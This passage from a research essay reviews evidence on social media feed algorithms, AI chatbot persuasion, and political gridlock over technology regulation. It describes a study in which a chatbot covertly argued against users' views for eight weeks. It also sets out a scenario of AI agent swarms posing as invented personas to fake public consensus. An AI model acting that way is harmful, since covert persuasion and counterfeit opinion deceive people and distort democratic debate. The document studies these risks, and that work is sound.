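Most of the good effects came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones were mainly in Europe and the United States. This may be partly because an outside source of news is a clear gain where the government controls the press, and losing trust in that government may be a sensible response. The reviewers counted the direction of effects but could not compare their sizes, so a trivial effect counted as much as a large one. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations in the main analysis, and few reported no effect, which may mean that some null results were not published.

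### Experiments on feeds

Experiments give firmer evidence about causes, and the largest ones found almost no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no detectable change in attitudes.

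However, Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit unreliable news. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the comparison group therefore saw less of it than usual.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a deeper reason for the null result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users of X, formerly Twitter, randomly assigned them to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did not need the company's cooperation, because X let users choose between the two feeds. In all, 4,965 people finished. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

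| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

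The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are all statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed favours conservative content and includes posts from accounts a user does not follow. Some users who saw these posts began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, so those activists would keep appearing after the algorithm was off. To check this, the researchers examined what the chronological feeds of users newly switched to the algorithmic feed would contain, and found that posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common than in the feeds of users who had never switched.

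On this account, people who had used the algorithm for years had already built up such a list, and they kept it when the algorithm was turned off. The same could be true of Facebook users in 2020. If so, the Meta experiments measured the effect of turning the algorithm off but little of the effect it had already had.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two effects come from different people, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who started on a chronological feed had rejected the default, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference between the two effects remained. They also note that the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and that it may depend on the preferences of X's owner.

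A shift towards conservative opinions does not in itself degrade public debate, and neither would a shift towards liberal ones. Affective polarization does degrade it, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on it in either direction. Their data on content are more worrying for deliberation, because the algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often.

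Reordering people's feeds can change their hostility toward the other party if it targets the right posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of disputed facts. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's feeds for a week.

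People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, compared with a control group. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each shift is at least as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but were gone by the final survey.

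They also found that polarizing posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. This is some evidence against the claim that platforms profit from outrage in particular, and it suggests that a platform could demote polarizing posts without losing much engagement.

### From individuals to a whole society

Piccardi and colleagues found three years' worth of change in one week, but that rate can't continue. At two degrees a week, the change would exceed the whole 100-degree scale within a year. The effect must level off or fade, but their data don't show which, because they took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended.

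Even a longer experiment on individuals would miss anything that platforms do to everyone at once, because it compares people who live in the same society. Suppose using a platform makes a person 2 degrees colder towards the other party. Suppose also that politicians have started insulting their opponents because insults do well online, and that this makes everyone 10 degrees colder, including people who don't use the platform. Researchers who pay a thousand people to quit will find a difference of 2 degrees, because the quitters still hear the insults. If the country had never had the platform, it would be 12 degrees warmer. The shared effect could also reduce hostility, for instance if platforms drew viewers away from partisan television. The experiment would then make the platform look worse than it is.

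People who think critics blame platforms too much often cite a 2017 finding by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro that polarization in the United States had grown most among the over-65s, the group least likely to use the internet or social media. This is good evidence that personal use was not the main cause. But platforms could still have contributed indirectly, since older people watch television programmes whose guests and producers spend much of their time online.

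Comparing whole regions captures some of these shared effects. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya followed the spread of mobile internet through more than 2,000 regions in 116 countries. Approval of the government fell as coverage arrived, and it fell most where the state censored the traditional press but not the internet. People also became more aware of actual corruption, so at least some of the lost trust had depended on citizens not knowing what their governments were doing.

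Even regional comparisons miss changes that reach a whole country at once, such as a party leader's new tone or the collapse of newspaper advertising. Only comparisons between countries can detect these changes, and few countries have long records. Boxell and colleagues studied twelve countries and found that hostility fell in half of them, although the internet spread through all twelve. Digital media therefore cannot have been enough on its own to increase hostility, though it may have made it worse in countries such as the United States, where the parties were already moving apart.

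## What does AI change in public debate?

Feed algorithms choose among existing messages, while chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language, write new ones. One operator can run thousands of chatbot conversations at once. Chatbots could affect deliberation by persuading people one at a time, by counterfeiting public opinion, or by replacing the sources people consult. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments. Large-scale counterfeiting of opinion is still mostly a forecast, and chatbots have only begun to replace other sources of news.

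### Persuading individuals

The largest experiments come from Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 AI models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again.

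When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, opinions moved 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27 percent. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text, increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In the more successful method, a model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so safeguards on commercial products would not stop a determined campaign.

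Personalization, in which a model tailors its arguments to what it knows about each voter, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, though many critics had worried about it most.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all models, 81 percent of factual claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasised information. A model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more convincing, so falsehood does not seem to be the source of the persuasion. More likely, models make more mistakes as they include more claims. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after the conversation.

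*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift lasted for weeks. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

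Tests of newer models have confirmed the main result but not every detail. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than real campaign videos. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, since a video lasted a minute at most and a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. Instructions to rely on information made some models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter.

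Chatbots also persuade people better than skilled debaters do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did equally well.

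Nearly all these participants were in paid studies, talking to a chatbot assigned to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla set out to study ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered an opening, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whatever their earnings. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

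The table compares these results with those from the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. Each figure is the change in the share of people who took the side argued for.

| Issue | What people saw | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | Campaign video | 13.5 |
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | Conversation with a chatbot | 20.3 |
| Minimum wage | Campaign video (from an earlier study) | 5.9 |
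| Minimum wage | Conversation with a chatbot | 13.6 |
| Universal basic income | One openly persuasive conversation | 21 |
| Universal basic income | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale detected a slight shift. The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, because after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 percent still never saw one. Even people who did see the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

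This is the best evidence so far on persuasion in everyday use. It matters for technology policy because most people have no firm opinion on basic income or on the rules for a new technology. It probably overstates how often people would meet covert arguments, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But a company could also seek a larger effect by retraining its model or making it argue harder, at a greater risk of discovery. Election campaigns may not be the main opportunity for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showing that in one week in September 2026 only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, while nearly 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

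### Counterfeiting public opinion

A campaign can also influence institutions by misleading them about what people think, without changing anyone's mind. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that "swarms" of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, could join online communities and fabricate a consensus.

In such a campaign, an operator might give the agents a message to spread. Each agent plays an invented person with a consistent history, joins a suitable group, and chats for weeks about football or school meals. One persona then raises the subject, and others agree in their own words, so no two posts match. The agents track which arguments get replies and adjust. Real members see many apparently independent people reach the same conclusion and assume it is the common view. Some who disagree stop posting. Eventually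 a reporter or a councillor repeats the message as the opinion of local residents.

A small swarm of fake personas could reverse the apparent majority in a local debate. Suppose 50 people in a local group discuss a planned gene-editing laboratory, with 30 against it and 20 in favour. Adding 40 invented supporters would turn a 60 percent majority against the laboratory into an apparent two-thirds majority for it. Readers would count the personas as 40 separate sources, although in the jury theorem's terms they are a single source.

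People have faked public opinion without AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments sent to a federal regulator in 2017 about internet rules were fake. Investigators can often spot fake comments because the same text repeats. AI makes it easy to word each message differently, which removes that clue.

The best evidence that AI-written emails would fool officials comes from a 2020 experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings that response rates differed by only 2 percent, and not at all on three of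 the issues.

The experiment shows that legislators could not reliably pick out machine-written letters, even from a model far weaker than today's. It measured replies rather than votes, so it doesn't show that fake letters change policy, and the student letters it used were not spontaneous appeals from constituents. The main protection against mass fake letters was the labour of writing thousands of them, which AI has largely removed. Legislators may now trust all letters less, and real constituents would then lose influence too.

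That would matter because letters carry information that polls lack. Kreps and Kriner explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) that most citizens know little about any given policy, so legislators use correspondence to find out who cares strongly about it. They considered polls mostly safe from AI at the time, but that is less true now, at least for online polls. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed almost all the standard checks for careless or automated answers.

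Ballot initiatives, which let citizens put a law to a public vote by collecting signatures, depend on a similar signal. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that they are "safety valves" for grievances that parliaments ignore. He also argues that AI makes them much cheaper to launch by drafting the text, finding sympathetic voters and organising volunteers. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI system funded by hidden backers gets a mass deportation law onto a European country's ballot within weeks. Invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for the law across thousands of forums, and it wins 58 percent of the vote.

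The scenario illustrates the danger clearly but is not evidence of it. Altman also traces several past election upsets to AI, including the 2016 Brexit vote, years before modern chatbots existed. And where officials check signatures against the electoral roll, AI can find willing signers but can't sign for them. Still, if campaigning became cheaper, a given number of signatures would show less commitment. Governments could respond by requiring more signatures, but this would also make initiatives harder for volunteers who don't use AI.

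### Influence campaigns so far

Documented campaigns fall well short of a swarm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regularly bans accounts that use its products for covert propaganda and scores each campaign's impact from 1 to 6. Few have scored above 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). In one failed campaign, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), accounts probably run from China posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. The company has a stake in that dispute, and it acknowledged that the campaign was exploiting concerns people already had.

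In October 2026, however, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns with more impact, a Russian one that scored 5 and an Iranian one that scored 4. The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz, which the government had to deny. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators also posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning the nationalist's admirers from entering the country.

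AI was only part of the reason for these results. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these reports they claimed credit for events they had not caused. AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. They also ran a fake research centre, where local employees wrote most of the material without knowing whom they were working for.

AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign, which used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago the Iranians would have struggled to write English that sounded so authentic. But many of the articles drew little reaction from readers.

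In OpenAI's investigation, campaigns that deceived editors at established outlets into running their stories seemed to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts. The newsrooms that might catch such deceptions are shrinking. OpenAI's scores rest on visible reactions, such as official denials, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The company also can't see campaigns that run entirely on other firms' models or on free ones, so the most capable operators may be missing from its record.

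### Replacing the sources people consult

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people in a survey covering dozens of countries used them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and 1 percent called them their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette.

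Among people who get news from chatbots, 42 percent ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask whether a source is reliable. A chatbot that answers these questions does part of an editor's job, and its mistakes reach everyone who asks the same thing. If the public relied on two or three chatbots, it would have fewer independent sources, so by the logic of the jury theorem, those chatbots would need to be clearly more accurate than the sources they replaced.

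Evidence on the accuracy of AI chatbots is mixed. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have a stake in the result. Companies have also replaced the tested models since then, so current error rates may well be lower.

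In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people in Britain to research political topics with a chatbot or with the realistic alternative, a search engine. Both groups gained about the same amount of knowledge. The two findings are compatible, because web searches also turn up errors, and a flawed answer can still leave someone better informed. Neither shows what will happen to the supply of reporting if readers stop visiting the news sites that chatbots draw on.

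### Correcting false beliefs

AI's ability to argue from large amounts of information can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. By comparison, the openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36.

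Other experiments have used the same technique to make people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Outside a study, somebody also has to start the conversation, which is an obstacle for correction as it is for covert persuasion. People who ask a chatbot whether a story is true have already begun to doubt it, and most people don't trust the answers. According to the Reuters Institute, 44 percent of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. The most intensive news consumers are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, with 18 percent doing so, compared with 7 percent of people who check the news once a day.

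## Do divided publics stop governments from deciding and enforcing?

Poor public debate affects how technology is steered only if it changes what governments do. How much it changes what they do depends partly on how many people have to agree before a law can pass.

### How disagreement blocks a law

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that comparing governments by their veto players is better than sorting them into presidential and parliamentary ones. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players or when their views are further apart.

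Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies a similar idea to the US Congress, where a bare majority is often not enough. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to prevent a vote, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The legislators whose votes complete these larger majorities are pivotal. An existing policy that lies between these legislators' preferred policies cannot be changed, and political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

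In a simple model, the rules on a technology range in strictness from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a ban). Every legislator prefers policies closer to their own position, and any change needs the consent of two pivotal legislators, at 45 and 55. If existing policy is at 50, the legislator at 45 rejects anything stricter and the legislator at 55 rejects anything looser. The same deadlock holds for any existing policy between 45 and 55, a range of 10 points. If the two legislators move to 25 and 75, the range grows to 50 points.

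The table shows the strictest new policy that both would accept. The more lenient legislator will accept a policy as far above their own position as existing policy is below it.

| Existing policy | Pivotal legislators at 45 and 55 | Pivotal legislators at 25 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | No change possible |
| 50 | No change possible | No change possible |

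Suppose current policy is at 10 and most legislators want to move it to 50. The moderate pair would allow this, but the polarized pair would block anything above 40. Polarized legislatures therefore pass smaller changes than most members want in some cases, and make no change in others.

A new technology usually starts with few rules of its own, close to 0 on the scale, so even the polarized pair could agree on 50. Division alone doesn't explain why a legislature fails to pass a first law, because failure requires a veto player who wants almost no rules.

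Revising a law is harder. Suppose a legislature sets policy at 50, and the technology then becomes so much more powerful that the same text restrains it only as much as a policy of 30 would have before. The moderate pair would repair the law, but the polarized pair could not agree to repair it, and it would keep weakening until its effect fell below 25. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view among political scientists that extra veto players make a government's commitments more credible but leave it less able to adapt.

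This model includes only the distance between views on policy, but hostility can block a deal just as firmly.

### What Congress still gets done

In *Polarized We Govern?*, Sarah Binder (2014) measured how often Congress fails to act, using unsigned *New York Times* editorials to list the issues it might have acted on. She checked what Congress and the president had done about each issue by the end of every two-year term. Deadlock on salient issues, which drew at least four editorials in a term, rose from 1947 to 2012. It reached 71 percent in 2011–12, about the same as in 1999–2000. Salient issues were, if anything, slightly less prone to deadlock than minor ones.

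Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. Whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency mattered less. Congress acted quickly in emergencies. It dealt with all eight salient issues that arose from the attacks of September 11, 2001, but deadlocked on just under half of the other salient issues in that term. A technology that causes a sudden disaster may therefore get a response when one that does harm gradually would not.

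One newspaper's editorials are an imperfect list of a country's problems. *Comparing Legislators and Legislatures* (Chiou and Rothenberg, 2007) also showed that conclusions from Binder's earlier work depended on how researchers measured legislators' preferences. But Binder counted stopgap laws as successes, so 71 percent is probably too low.

David Mayhew had reached the more cheerful conclusion in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that Congress enacted about as many major laws under divided party control as under a single party. James Curry and Frances Lee extend this case to the present in *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026). Over the past fifty years, the average new law passed with 77 votes in the Senate and 78 percent of the House, and polarization has barely changed this. They also listed 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. Congress enacted laws on 152 of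 them, and the majority did so without significant support from the other party in only 14 percent of those cases. More often, it dropped whatever its opponents disliked most.

Curry and Lee also object to putting policy on a single scale. In March 2020, Senate Republicans proposed about $1 trillion of pandemic relief, and Democrats called it inadequate. Negotiators kept the Republicans' priorities and added the Democrats' instead of looking for a midpoint, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion package. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which supports American semiconductor manufacturing, also passed with votes from both parties. Such deals are easiest when there is money to share out, and restrictions on a technology offer less to trade.

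Binder's results are compatible with Curry and Lee's, because she counts the problems left unresolved and they mostly describe the laws that passed. In their earlier *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee found that majority parties got nothing on 49 percent of their priorities between 1985 and 2016, and that failure became more common over time. Krehbiel's model also predicts broad support for successful bills. If a bill needs votes from both parties to pass, the laws that exist will have had such votes, however many other bills failed.

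Congress now passes fewer but longer laws, and Curry and Lee argue that its total output by page has not fallen. Page counts are weak evidence that Congress can make hard choices. By December 3, it had enacted 83 laws from its 2026 session, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*. Four of them, two of them spending bills, filled 80 percent of the pages. Many of the others transfer parcels of land or honour people and places. Including 72 laws from the 2025 session, the current Congress has enacted 155. The previous Congress passed 274, the lowest total in modern times according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. The current Congress has a month left, and the last weeks are often busy.

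A majority can sometimes avoid the filibuster by using special procedures for budgets and for cancelling recent regulations. Curry and Lee list seven party-line victories since 2009, six of which relied on such procedures. These victories can be short-lived. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created tax credits for wind, solar power and electric vehicles. Three years later, after companies had committed billions of dollars, the other party's budget law began to phase many of them out. The reversal followed a change of government, not a finding that the technologies worked badly. When policy switches with each election, it is hard to learn whether a particular policy was a mistake.

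### Parliaments with many parties

Most democracies have no filibuster, but many have coalition governments, in which any partner can block a decision. In *Democracies In The Age Of Fragmentation*, Pildes (2022) argues that political power across the West has scattered among so many parties, groups and individuals that governments struggle to act. He thinks new media encourage this political fragmentation, which is different from the fragmentation of audiences. Germany's two main parties regularly won over 90 percent of the vote between them in the 1970s, but won 49 percent in 2021. Germany took six months to form a government after its 2017 election, and the Netherlands took nine in 2021. Spain held four national elections between 2015 and 2019.

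These are delays in forming governments, and Pildes does not measure whether the governments that eventually formed passed fewer laws. He also names several causes besides the media, including globalization, the 2008 financial crisis and conflict over immigration.

Pildes's account of France is more useful for separating the effects of voting rules from those of public acceptance. President Emmanuel Macron's party had a parliamentary majority when he proposed raising the diesel tax to limit climate change, so no opponent in parliament could block it. The Yellow Vests, a protest movement that organised through dozens of Facebook pages, then occupied roundabouts and marched every weekend for a year. The government abandoned the increase in December 2018. The movement had no leaders, which Pildes argues left ministers with nobody to negotiate with.

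A government with few veto players had made a decision but could not carry it out. Degraded debate was only part of the reason. Rural drivers had few alternatives to the car, so the tax would have cost them money even if they had been better informed.

### Trust and compliance in the pandemic

The pandemic tested enforcement in almost every country at once, because rules on distancing and vaccination depended on whole populations cooperating. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. The study adjusted estimated infection rates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as altitude, income and population density. It then looked for links between the adjusted rates and nearly thirty other factors, including hospital beds, corruption and trust.

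Countries where people had more trust in government and in each other had fewer infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infections. If the links with trust were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by 13 percent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40 percent. In middle-income and rich countries, where vaccines were easier to get, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates.

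The estimates may well overstate the effect of trust. Competent governments earn trust and also control disease, so part of the link could reflect competence. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The larger effect was also for trust in other people, which differs from trust in newspapers or officials. A country could have excellent journalism and still have many people who expect their neighbours to ignore the rules. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports a similar link within one country, where higher social trust went with fewer deaths.

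Trust also seems to have helped countries detect COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports more complete records of cases and deaths in countries where people trusted health workers, perhaps because more people there sought tests. It reports no such link with trust in government.

Experiments can isolate the effect of false information. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports one from September 2020, before any vaccine was generally available. The experiment randomly assigned people in Britain and the United States to see either misleading or factual social media posts. Among those who had said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine, the misleading posts reduced that intention by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4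 in the United States, relative to the factual posts. Misleading posts that sounded scientific reduced people's intention to vaccinate more than other misleading posts did.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three in which a single true or false item made no significant difference to willingness to be vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small. These studies measured what people said they would do, usually straight after one brief exposure. Heidi Larson, who worked on the British and American trial, said in Imperial College London's account that the trial could not reproduce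 a real social media platform. People who hear the same claim for a year from politicians and friends may react differently.

American death records give a better idea of the cumulative effect. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) matched deaths in Ohio and Florida to voter registrations. Before vaccines were open to all adults, excess death rates among Republicans and Democrats were similar. Afterwards the rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans, and the gap was wider in counties with low vaccination rates. Both groups lived under the same state governments and could get the same free vaccine, so neither voting rules nor a shortage of doses explains the difference. The study had no data on who had been vaccinated, and Republicans and Democrats differ in other ways, but those differences existed before the gap opened. This is some of the strongest evidence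 that a public policy can be defeated when people split along party lines over whom to believe.

Public division mainly hinders policies that need mass cooperation. Reducing lead in petrol did not, because the EPA only had to inspect a limited number of refineries, and it mattered little whether their managers trusted the agency.

### Oversight without reporters

Rules for companies and officials still depend on someone checking that they are followed, and local newspapers used to do much of that checking. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), studied how American local governments' borrowing changed after a newspaper closed. Interest rates on their bonds rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points compared with those of similar places that kept their newspapers. On a $65 million loan over ten years, an extra tenth of a percentage point costs $650,000,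 roughly the study's estimate for a typical bond issue.

Lenders apparently wanted compensation for the risk that nobody was watching the government. They had some reason to, since government wages and deficits also rose after newspapers closed. Economic decline could make a town lose both its newspaper and its good credit, but the researchers still found the effect when they compared neighbouring counties and when they used the arrival of Craigslist, a free classified-ads website that took revenue from newspapers regardless of the local economy.

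Local newspaper closures also weaken the enforcement of rules on companies. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) found that after a local paper closed, nearby plants owned by listed companies committed 1.1 percent more violations and paid 15 percent more in penalties. Regulators evidently still caught many offenders, but undetected violations may have risen further, since reporters often tip regulators off.

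Press coverage also affects national legislators. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (James Snyder and David Strömberg, 2010) compares congressional districts that closely match newspaper markets with districts that don't, a difference that arises for reasons unrelated to politics. Where the match was poor, papers covered the local member of Congress less and voters knew less about the member. Those members appeared at fewer committee hearings and voted against their party less often. Less local news may add to the party discipline that makes deadlock more likely.

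These three findings about lost reporting support a causal interpretation better than the evidence on trust does, but the effects are modest.

### Rival explanations

Voting rules explain much of why American deadlock is high, but not why it has increased. The Senate already had the filibuster during the productive 1960s, and ending one was formally harder then, because until 1975 it took two thirds of the senators voting. Since the 1960s, the parties have moved further apart and the minority has used the filibuster more readily. Rules and polarization also magnify each other's effects. In the earlier example, moving other legislators to 25 and 75 would block nothing if the law needed only the consent of a legislator at 50. Binder adds that control of Congress has been more closely contested since 1980, which gives a minority party a reason to wait for the next election instead of accepting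 half of what it wants. She could not separate such tactics from real disagreement over policy.

Unequal influence is a more fundamental challenge, because public debate matters little if governments ignore the public. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. It found that the views of the average citizen had almost no independent effect on which proposals became policy, after accounting for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups. It also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even changes that about 80 percent of the public supported became policy only about 43 percent of the time.

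Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Using the same data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Gilens answers that getting what you want because richer people also want it is luck, not influence. His objection is reasonable, but the close split on disputed proposals suggests that ordinary opinion has some influence.

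The data end before social media existed, so unequal influence predates the current state of debate. It probably best explains inaction when a rich industry backs a technology and few voters are paying attention, as with lead. It explains less well why Congress can't pass some laws that businesses want.

Legislators may also fail to act because they do not understand the technology. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to explain new technologies to its members. The office's board had equal numbers from each party, and its staff produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, closed the office, which cost roughly $20 million a year. House committees lost about a third of their staff the same year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal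 programmes for Congress, has since taken on some of the work and expanded its technology team in 2019.

No one has isolated the effect of the closure on later laws, and Congress had been slow to act on lead and other hazards before the office existed. American states offer a better comparison because their legislatures vary widely in resources. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that legislatures with little staff and short sessions were more likely to copy model bills from a business-backed group. Losing expertise can therefore make influence more unequal, because someone else will supply the missing analysis. The loss of expertise also overlaps with partisan division. Some Republicans had thought the office was biased against their policies, and closing it removed one of the few sources of technical advice that both parties shared.

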